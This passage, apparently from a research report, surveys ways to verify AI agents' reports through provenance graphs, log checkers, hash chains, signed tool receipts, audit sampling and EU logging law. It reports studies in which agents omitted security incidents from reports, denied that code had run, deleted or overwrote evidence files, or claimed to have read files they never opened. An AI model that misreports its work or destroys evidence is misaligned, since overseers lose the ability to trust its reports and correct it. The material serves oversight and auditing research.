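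Each kind of link also takes different work to establish. A harness can record directly that a call opened contract 26. Finding out whether the article changed the agent's conclusion requires rerunning the task without it or tracing its influence some other way, because the order of events alone doesn't show that it did. A person or a model has to read both a passage and a claim to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Recording every word the agent produced would settle neither question. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to put less effort into finer logs and more into the ability to replay runs and a procedure for judging support. They treat an agent's own citations as the weakest kind of link, since an agent can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

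The survey identifies three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one or two of its uses, such as verifying claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
- None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Descriptions of the systems rarely report any protection of the records against later changes.

Wang and colleagues found their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent coder repeated their judgements, so they may have missed systems that fill these gaps. But a user who buys an agent today should expect, at best, a list of tool calls with no links to the sentences in the agent's report.

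### How LEDGER links a claim to its evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that tries to supply those connections. It works in five steps:

1. Software running alongside the agent copies the session's transcript. Fixed rules turn the copy into "trace records" of messages, tool calls and results, each with a pointer back to the original.
2. A tracing model groups related records into "evidence nodes", for instance by joining a command to its output. Files, tables, plots and code changes get nodes of their own.
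3. The tracing model groups these nodes into phases of the work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
4. It adds labelled links. An action "uses" one file and "produces" another, a change is "checked_by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim.
5. A reviewer selects a claim, follows its links back to the files, actions and checks behind it, and opens the original records.

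In the contracts report, a reviewer could select "Three lack the clause" and follow a link to the entry for contract 26. The two pages of text there would be a reason to doubt the claim. If the system worked well, the claim "all 40" would link to only 31 opened files.

Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies, both using Codex. In the first, the agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because an optional piece of software was missing, and the network connected this failure to the repair, the successful second run and the published tables and plot. In the second, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The reviewer could see which existing code the agent had read before deciding where to put the function.

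These cases show that the system can produce a usable path from a claim to its evidence, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the links are right or whether they help reviewers catch more errors. They acknowledge that everything the system builds on top of the trace records is a model's interpretation, which may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. So they keep the original records available, though reviewers would have to open them. In the studies of web agents, a tidier display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

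### Why an outcome needs a link to a check

LEDGER's labels "produces" and "checked_by" are easy to confuse when an agent reports an outcome. If an agent edits a program and reports that a bug is fixed, the edit is evidence that the agent changed the code, but not that the change worked. When the coding agent tried to repair a database with missing tables, a link to its edit would have looked like good evidence, but only a later action, such as listing the tables after a restart, could have shown whether they existed.

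The check must also come after the last change that could affect the outcome, and it must test what the report claims. In the NetworkX case, the agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. The first run could not support any claim about the safeguard because the safeguard did not exist yet. The agent's final message mentioned only one passing run, but the network showed which test had covered which behaviour.

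In the contracts log, the entry for sending an email to supplier 12 shows that the agent tried to send it. Only the mail server's entry, which serves as the check, shows that the message bounced.

### A record outside the agent's reach

A list of tool calls records only each command and what it printed, which may not include everything the command did to the computer. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave 15 models routine data-processing tasks in a workspace with a security hazard that could cause unwanted code to run. The code was harmless and left a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that was created, changed, renamed or deleted.

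The unwanted code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and the agent mentioned the security problem in its final report in only 13 of those 62. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although the outside records showed 2, 6 and 19 runs.

Ignorance can't explain most of the reports that left out the problem. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent noted some sign of the risk in writing at some point. Even if every report that mentioned the problem came from one of those 46 trials, in at least 33 of them the agent noted a sign of the problem but didn't report it.

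Inspecting the workspace afterwards would not always have revealed the event either, because agents had deleted the marker file in six trials and overwritten it in four. The monitor still had the file's history in those trials. In another trial, an agent wrote its own summary where the marker file would have been. A check of the final files counted this as an incident, but the file records and the agent's commands together showed that the unwanted code had never run.

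The study used one harness and only six trials per model, in an unusual environment without network access, and some agents may have realised that it was a test. Its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. Regardless of those percentages, at least one record has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because an agent that can edit its workspace can destroy evidence there, even by accident.

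### Logs that are too long to read

The contracts log fits on a screen because most of its entries are alike. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that an agent may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). People who delegate a task to save time won't read all of that.

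Few questions about a report require reading the whole log. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what an analysis is meant to establish before starting it. To check an agent's claim that it opened all 40 files in a folder, for example, a short program can compare the folder listing with the file names the log records as opened and return the nine that are missing. The check would take no longer with 4,000 files.

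Other mechanical checks are weaker than they look. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a rule that every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in some tool output, so one unmatched item fails the whole answer. They asked three models where to find functions and classes in 16 software projects. With ordinary instructions, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of their correct answers passed the rule. Elkoussy and Perez think the models often recalled the answers from training instead of looking them up.

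The rule is also too lenient in other ways. An answer that names nothing passes, so a refusal counts as supported. In the contracts run, all 40 file names would pass because they appear in the folder listing. The rule can flag answers that deserve a closer look, but a pass is weak evidence that an answer is supported.

### Models as readers of logs

A second model's summary of the log is another report. The automated claim checker in the study of everyday sessions performed poorly, and several groups measured the accuracy of other models in 2026.

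*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Sauron. One model searches the log and the final files for evidence about a specific requirement. A separate step compares each of that model's claims with the cited source, by exact matching where possible and otherwise with a model that sees only the claim and the source. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and lists the evidence with the verdict.

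On 2,586 requirements that people had already judged, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, where both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. A checker that saw only the agents' final responses scored 0.65. In a separate test with planted failures, Sauron caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of sound runs. The response-only checker did worse than random guessing, flagging 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the sound ones. When given the full log, the same checker caught 84% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones.

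Most of Sauron's advantage came from access to the log. In a smaller test, removing the log lowered its score by 0.15, while removing the step that verified its claims lowered it by only 0.03. Sauron's developers produced these results themselves, and both sets of runs came from one internal collection, so Sauron may do less well elsewhere.

Dai and colleagues gave three models the logs of coding runs. In 74% to 91% of the main runs, the models identified the fault the agent had been working on, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But all three overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers changed one item in a log, the model with the fewest false alarms noticed about half the changes.

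*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the step that caused a run to fail. A sample of 50 failed runs had an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. Agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, so a checker has to work out which mistakes still mattered. The models were less accurate on longer runs.

| What the model had to do with the log | Result | Source |
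|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a run met a stated requirement | F1 of 0.96 | Sanayei and colleagues |
| Detect a planted failure | 97% caught, 2% false alarms | Sanayei and colleagues |
| Identify the fault a coding agent had worked on | 74–91% of runs | Dai and colleagues |
| Notice a changed log | 49% caught, 5% false alarms | Dai and colleagues |
| Locate real errors and name their type | 44% in general tasks, 10% in coding | Sanayei and colleagues |
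| Find the decisive error in a failed run | 34% on average, 24% in long coding runs | Qi and colleagues |

The last four rows show the best result from any model or system in each study, with two exceptions. The third gives the range for three models, and the fourth leaves out a model that caught more changes but raised many more false alarms.

A checker's approval can be worth a lot or very little. Suppose one claim in five is false. If a checker catches 97% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, the chance that a claim it approves is false is

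0.2 × 0.03 / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.8%.

By the same calculation, if the checker that failed in the study of everyday sessions approved a claim, the chance that the claim was false would fall only from 20% to about 15%.

Models answer questions about a log best when the question is narrow and the answer lies in a few entries. "Which of these 40 files did the agent open, and in which entries?" is a better request than "Is this report accurate?" The user can verify the answer by opening the entries it cites, which isn't possible with a summary that cites none. If the log may have been altered, the user needs a second record to compare it with, because reading the log more carefully would help little.

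### Opening a source and understanding it

Even a complete log shows only that a contract's text reached the model. The agent may have misread it, as some models did with the faulty proofs in OverclaimBench. The agent's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it did, since Wang and colleagues point out that such reasoning is more text from the model, not an observation of how the model produced its answer.

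For many claims, though, the user doesn't need to know whether the agent understood the source. If contract 7 has no termination clause, the report is right about contract 7, however the agent reached that conclusion. The user can check all three contracts on the list by reading three documents instead of 40.

The agent has also implied that the other 28 contracts it opened do have the clause. The user can ask it to quote each clause with a page number, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the logged text. This test would catch an invented quotation, but a genuine one might still come from the wrong clause, such as one about the end of a warranty, so a person would have to read 28 short passages.

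This doesn't work when a conclusion depends on many passages, such as a judgement that the contracts as a whole expose the company to little risk. No single quotation could confirm it, and the log would show only that the agent had opened the material. The user would then need evidence that the agent judges such material well, such as its results on contracts that lawyers had already assessed.

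## Signed and tamper-evident records of an agent's actions

Every check on the contracts log assumed that nobody had falsified it. The harness wrote most of that log, so anyone who controls the harness or can edit its files could change the entry for contract 26 from 2 pages to 14. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents' transcripts sometimes contain false tool calls.

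Cryptography can expose later changes to a log and tie each entry to the holder of a particular key. But the key holder can still sign a false entry, so the value of a signed record depends heavily on who signs it.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a very different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different documents with the same hash. Someone who has kept the hash of contract 26, but not its text, can therefore tell whether a file is an exact copy of that contract.

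A hash chain applies this to a list of entries. The hash stored with each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The first entry uses an agreed starting value, such as zero.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version might multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number of pages the file tool returned, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the tool returned all 9 pages of contract 25, 2 of the 14 pages of contract 26, and all 11 pages of contract 27, and somebody later changes the 2 to 14.

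| Entry | Pages logged | Stored hash | Pages after the change | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 25 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Contract 26 | 2 | 29 | 14 | 41 |
| Contract 27 | 11 | 98 | 11 | 34 |

A checker who recomputes the chain gets 41 where the log has 29, so the entry for contract 26 must have changed. If the forger replaces 29 with 41, the mismatch moves to contract 27. The forger can make the log consistent by replacing every later hash too, but a user who had saved the final value, 98, somewhere safe would see that the log now ends in 34. The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing the 11 pages to 75 would bring the last value back to 98, but nobody knows how to find such a substitute with SHA-256.

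A hash chain is weakest at its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last entry.

A secret key stops a forger from recomputing the chain. In a keyed hash, usually called an HMAC, the same key creates the hash and checks it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to alter a log protected this way, for instance by deleting an entry or swapping two. The check caught every attempt, but the simulated attacker did not have the key.

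Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, so if the user's company showed a supplier an HMAC-protected log in a dispute, the supplier could reasonably object that the company might have forged it. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a second key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not create them.

Neither method prevents the keyholder from recording something false. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harness called aider, which they made keep a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs they made it leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 insert a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false logs after the harness wrote them.

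### How a tool receipt works

A receipt is a record of one tool call, signed by a party other than the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the harness executes each tool call the model requests and signs a receipt for it with an HMAC key. The harness gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. The model can still falsely write "I emailed supplier 26", but it can't create a valid receipt for an email the harness didn't send.

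Each receipt contains:

- an identifier
- the name of the tool
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output
- the number of results
- "facts", such as names or prices, that fixed rules extract from the output
- the time and duration of the call
- the signature

Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the paper's signature formula leaves out the number of results, the facts and the duration. Someone who could edit stored receipts might therefore change a count of 31 to 40 without invalidating the signature. Anyone who had kept the original output could still detect the change by recounting the results. Including every field in the signature would fix the problem.

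The harness also prompts the model to label each factual claim in its answer with a class and the supporting receipt. Basu adapted the classes from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy with a theory of the sources of knowledge.

| Class of claim | Example from the contracts job | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "The folder holds 40 files" | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts match the claim |
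| Inference | "Supplier 12 has probably moved" | The facts behind the inference appear in receipts |
| Comparison | "Contracts 7 and 9 use the same template" | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "The supplier's website gives a new address" | The agent fetched that page |
| Absence | "Contract 7 doesn't mention termination" | The search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | "Suppliers rarely object to such requests" | No check is possible, so the software flags the claim |

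Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of answers included these labels. The software treats an answer without them as ungrounded, but it can still catch some errors, such as a number that doesn't match the receipt.

A claim can match a receipt and still be false. Suppose the agent says "I read all 40 contracts" and cites the receipt for listing the folder. That receipt contains the number 40, so a check that compared only the numbers would pass. To test the claim, the software would have to count the receipts for opening files, and there are only 31. Claims that something is absent have a similar weakness. A genuine receipt may show that a search for "termination" found nothing, but the contracts could still contain a termination clause in different words.

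### How well the receipts caught errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. Basu reports that the system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the sound responses and added 12 milliseconds to each response.

Detection rates ranged from 94% for tool calls that never happened to 78% for web sources that the agent had never fetched. Each of the six error types had 200 examples, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The paper reports a different overall rate and doesn't explain the difference.

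The method was also well suited to catching the planted errors. To imitate an invented tool call, for example, Basu inserted a reference to a nonexistent receipt. An agent that had opened 31 files might cite genuine receipts but exaggerate what they support. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the planted ones, so the 91% is a poor guide to how many overclaims the system would catch in practice.

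### Why Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation ran correctly without revealing the private data involved. Researchers have applied these proofs to AI models, so a provider can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Basu objects that current methods take minutes per query and usually need specialised hardware.

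The more basic objection is that a model can run correctly and still write a false sentence. If the contracts agent writes "I read all 40 contracts" after opening 31, a zero-knowledge proof could establish that the model produced that sentence, but the report would still be false. Faster proofs would remove the practical objection but not this one. Proofs are useful for other purposes, such as detecting a provider that has secretly substituted a cheaper model, and a system could use them alongside receipts.

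### Who should sign

In Basu's design, the harness holds the key. This may be good enough for a user who runs the harness on their own computer and keeps the key away from the agent, since the user then relies only on their own software and the tools it calls. If a vendor runs the harness, the vendor can sign anything it likes. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes this objection to Basu's receipts and proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign instead. For the contracts job, that would be the mail provider for the emails. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

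1. The agent presents an access token that contains the user's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
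4. The user searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the mail provider's signature. But the user still has to trust the provider to sign truthfully and protect its key, a registry to match keys to services, and the log's operator to return every receipt. Figuera points out that an operator could return only 10 of 20 receipts, and each of the 10 would pass every check.

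This arrangement also requires an outside service to sign the records. If the contracts are in cloud storage, the storage provider could sign a receipt for each file it delivers, and 40 receipts would be good evidence that the agent had received all 40 files. If the folder is on the user's own disk, no outside service sees the agent open the files. The mail provider could still support the claim about the emails, but nobody could support the coverage claim in this way.

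Bindschaedler and colleagues address disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to keep their records. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 entries or so, it hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. With a batch of 100, a company can prove that one entry belongs to it by disclosing that entry and seven other hashes. The recorder then joins the new root, *M*ₜ, to the previously published value and hashes the two together:

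*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

It publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Anyone who then rewrites the earlier entries creates a mismatch with the published value. This also exposes a company that shows two parties different versions of its log. In the tests, a hash chain alone could not detect that.

The user must still trust the recorder to write the truth, and somebody has to preserve the original entries because the blockchain holds only hashes. An attacker who takes over the computer can falsify everything recorded from then on, as well as any earlier entries whose hashes are not yet on the blockchain. If the agent makes one call per second and hashes are published in batches of 100, the attacker can falsify up to 100 seconds of earlier work.

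Dai and colleagues instead rely on a second record, kept by software outside the harness. The software logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 false aider logs that had passed their own hash-chain checks.

In a harder case, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the record of traffic with the model contained the same false result. But the second writer had also logged the test program's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In the contracts job, a record of traffic with the model would show that it had received only two pages of contract 26, even if the harness later logged 14.

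| Who makes the record | Whom the user must still trust | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The harness (Basu) | Whoever runs the harness and its tools | 91% of planted errors caught, 4% false alarms, 12 ms per response |
| The receiving service (Figuera) | The service, the key registry and the operator of the public log | 0.45 ms to create a receipt and 0.28 ms to check it; 467 bytes each |
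| A recorder that publishes hashes (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | The recorder when it writes each entry | All tested edits, deletions, reorderings and duplicate versions caught; 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per entry |
| A second writer outside the harness (Dai and colleagues) | Whoever runs the second writer | 64 of 66 planted alterations caught, no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs |

These results are not directly comparable. Basu tested whether claims matched receipts, while Bindschaedler et al. and Dai et al. tested whether anyone could falsify a log unnoticed. Figuera measured only speed and size, using a laptop and a simulated public log, and did not test the protocol against attacks.

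Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence that a record can expose a dishonest harness, because their software had to find falsehoods that the harness had written. They also found a way to reduce the need to trust whoever runs the second writer, which is to compare its record with the model provider's own copies of the model calls. In one set of runs, the two matched exactly for all 708 calls.

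### A receipt for "I emailed those suppliers"

Suppose the mail provider signs a receipt whenever it accepts an email. The contracts agent emailed suppliers 7 and 12 and saved a draft to supplier 26, so the user should find two receipts.

| What the user wants to know | What the receipts can prove |
|---|---|
| Did the agent ask the provider to email supplier 7? | Yes, including the time and a hash of the request |
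| What did the provider answer? | "Accepted for sending" |
| Did the message arrive? | Nothing, since the receipt predates delivery |
| Did the agent email supplier 26 or anyone else? | Only as much as the set of receipts is complete |
| Were these the right suppliers? | Nothing |
| Were the contracts in the folder up to date? | Nothing |

The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the user needs a copy of the request to confirm what the agent wrote. If the copy's hash matches the one in the receipt, the user knows the exact recipient and text that the provider accepted. The receipt for supplier 12 remains valid even though the message later bounced, because the provider accepted the message for sending.

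The missing third receipt disproves the agent's claim only if the provider signs a receipt for every email and the user has received them all. Zhao proves more generally that if an agent's operator can leave out an action without changing any independent record, no signature or hash chain on the operator's own log can establish that the log is complete.

Receipts also can't show whether the agent chose the right suppliers. If it had emailed supplier 8 by mistake, the mail provider would have signed an equally valid receipt. A receipt for opening contract 7 could prove which text the agent received, but not that the text was still in force.

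A company may also want proof that a person approved each email. In Zhao's constructed case, an agent's chat window logs that an employee confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for it. A signature on the chat log would prove only that the window recorded a confirmation under the employee's account.

Another email in the same case has much better support. The permission server recorded the employee's approval of a particular recipient and the hash of a particular attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash to that recipient, and the agent's log matches both records. Because each of the three records has a different writer, a false entry in one would probably conflict with the others. But none of them shows whether the employee read the attachment before approving it.

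### Cost, privacy and uptake

Creating receipts costs very little. At 512 bytes per entry, the 37 entries in the contracts log would take up about 19 kilobytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a hash after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both estimates depend on fees, which change often. Protecting keys, storing the original inputs and outputs, and checking the receipts are likely to be the larger expense.

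Detailed records can also expose private information, such as the text of contracts and the addresses of suppliers. Sello encrypts each receipt's contents, but anyone can see which service signed the receipt, and anyone with the access token can find all the receipts linked to that token. If the user loses the decryption key, the contents become permanently unreadable.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three entries out of 1,000 without revealing the rest. This protects the other entries only if the auditor never gets the key for the whole batch. With *aiAuthZ* (2026), a company can delete an entry's encrypted contents but keep its place in the hash chain, so the remaining chain still verifies. After the deletion, nobody can use that entry to check what the agent wrote or received.

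Few users can obtain independent records today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log.

Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026 and admits that they have little reason to. Regulation might require receipts, payment systems might make them a condition of settlement, or customers might pay more for services that issue them. Several rival projects already produce signed receipts, but most leave the signing key with the agent's platform or operator. One exception is Signet, in which the server that an agent calls also signs its response.

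Engineers have submitted several proposals for a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) proposes signed records of decisions to allow or refuse a request. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) covers the policy decision, the attempted action and its outcome. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts an existing design for public logs of signed statements, and *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) links the fields of a receipt to legal requirements. These are individual drafts, which expire after at most six months unless renewed, so a vendor that follows one is not yet following an agreed standard.

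The working-group draft that grew out of Kasselman and colleagues' proposal has more standing and requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval. Until such standards are in place, Zhao advises anyone offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask the vendor which record the agent does not write.

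## Audits, legal duties to keep records, and machine records in court

A company whose agents finish hundreds of jobs a month won't compare every report with its log, even if the logs are securely signed. But it can compare a random sample, and the result can justify belief in reports that nobody checked.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a share *f* of an agent's reports are false, and an auditor picks reports at random and checks them. Each one has a 1 − *f* chance of being true, so the chance that *n* of them are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false report is therefore

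1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of reports are false, 59 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Financial auditors call this discovery sampling. The number of checks needed rises quickly as false reports become rarer.

| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose the company checks 300 contract reviews and finds no false report. The true rate of false reports is then probably below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more, an audit of this size would have caught at least one about 95% of the time. How confident the company should be depends a little on what it believed beforehand. If it had considered every possible rate equally likely, there is now a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, and the chance that the next report is false is 1 in 302. If it already had strong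 evidence of a 2% rate, it should be less confident that the rate is below 1%.

After such an audit, a user who reads "I read all 40 contracts" has a good reason to believe it without opening the log. The audit has measured how reliable the agent's reports are, which is what reliabilists care about, and a user who knows the result also has the evidence that evidentialists require.

An audit that finds errors gives a rough estimate of how often reports are false. If 3 of 60 reports are false, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Even at 1%, a company that receives 1,000 reports a month gets about ten false ones, and the audit doesn't identify them.

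### When the result carries over to unchecked reports

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks reports at random. An auditor who always checks the shortest jobs learns nothing about the long ones, where agents skip more. If the company cares about folders of more than 30 files, it needs 59 checks of those folders alone. The auditor should also choose reports after the agent has sent them, so that nothing in the job can signal an audit. Taking every report from one or two days is risky because errors can cluster. A broken file tool might cause errors in a whole afternoon's reports but not in the rest of the month's.

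The checks must also be accurate. If a check recognises a false report with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If a check detects a false report only half the time (*d* = 0.5), 59 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one when 5% of reports are false, and 300 clean checks show only that the rate of false reports is probably below about 2%. A *d* that low is realistic, since the automated checker in the study of everyday sessions caught fewer than half of the claims that the human coder rejected. An auditor who compares the report only with the log cannot detect a misread clause (*d* = 0), so such an audit supports belief in the agent's coverage claims but not in its reading of the contracts.

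Finally, the agent and its tasks must not have changed since the audit. A new model, a new file tool or an instruction to keep reports short could each alter the error rate, and the vendor may make such changes without the user noticing.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes an audit trail that covers the life of a system, rather than a single run as the harness's log does. The trail is a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as training runs, evaluations and deployments, to the approvals and waivers people gave for them. A reader can use it to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. Ojewale also provides open-source software for building such a trail, which includes small components that report events, a store that accepts only additions, and an interface for auditors.

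If the trail showed that the vendor had replaced the model on 3 March, the company would know not to rely on checks from February. Like an agent's log, the trail works only if nobody leaves out an entry.

### Who can see the records

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which makes them in some ways easier to follow than human agents. It also notes that AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Auditors can handle the volume by sampling the records, if they can get access to them.

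*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, assessed three ways of making agents' activity visible: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. For each, it described versions that differed in how much they revealed and how intrusive they were. It distinguished visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced an output. Checking an agent's report that "I read all 40 contracts" requires only visibility. The paper also discussed what its proposals would mean for privacy and the concentration of power, since a company that stored the logs of millions of agents would know a great deal about the people using them.

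Many developers still disclose little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed action traces and visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, public documents didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

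A customer who can't see the records might rely on someone else's tests, but these are also scarce. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25. Only four agents had their own system cards, rather than documents about the underlying model. Testing the model alone leaves out the harness, the tools and the summarising of long runs, all of which affect what an agent reports.

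These figures describe what developers publish, so some agents may keep good logs that their makers haven't described. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of 30 responded with substantive comments.

Responsibility for the records may also be split. HubSpot doesn't know every setting in which customers will use the business agents they build with its Breeze tool, and customers can't inspect the model's behaviour, so neither may have enough information to audit a report alone. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. If the website logs the request, it has a record of the visit that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

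### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system in use. A provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

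Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article states the purposes of the logs but doesn't specify which fields they must contain.

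Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These articles don't require signatures, receipts or a log writer independent of the provider.

The contracts agent would probably fall outside these duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and reviewing supplier contracts isn't among them. The duties would normally apply to an agent that screened job applications. If such an agent reported that it had assessed all 400 applications but had opened only 310, a log of its file openings would show the discrepancy. The employer and the vendor would each have to keep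 any logs they controlled.

These articles would give neither a rejected applicant nor the employee who received the agent's report a right to read the logs. The employee's access would depend on the employer and its contract with the vendor. National authorities can request logs from the provider. The applicant can rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and data protection law may entitle the applicant to personal data from the log. But the explanation comes from the employer, who may know only what the agent reported.

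Six months is also short for errors that surface late. If an agent overlooks a contract without a termination clause, the company may discover this only when it tries to leave the contract. By then, an operator that keeps logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the log years earlier.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an EU regulation amending the Act, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI under EU product-safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated these changes from a larger package and hurried them through so they would take effect before the old deadline.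 Until the duties apply, a user who wants logs has to obtain them by contract or by running the harness.

### The Horizon convictions

Courts have long had to decide whether to believe records that one side controls. The British Post Office's Horizon case shows the danger of courts believing a computer when the accused can't examine its records.

Post office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed, and it prosecuted many of them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

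In 2018, Computer Weekly recounts, 555 former subpostmasters fought the Post Office in the High Court over the reliability of the Horizon system. The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed many convictions at once.

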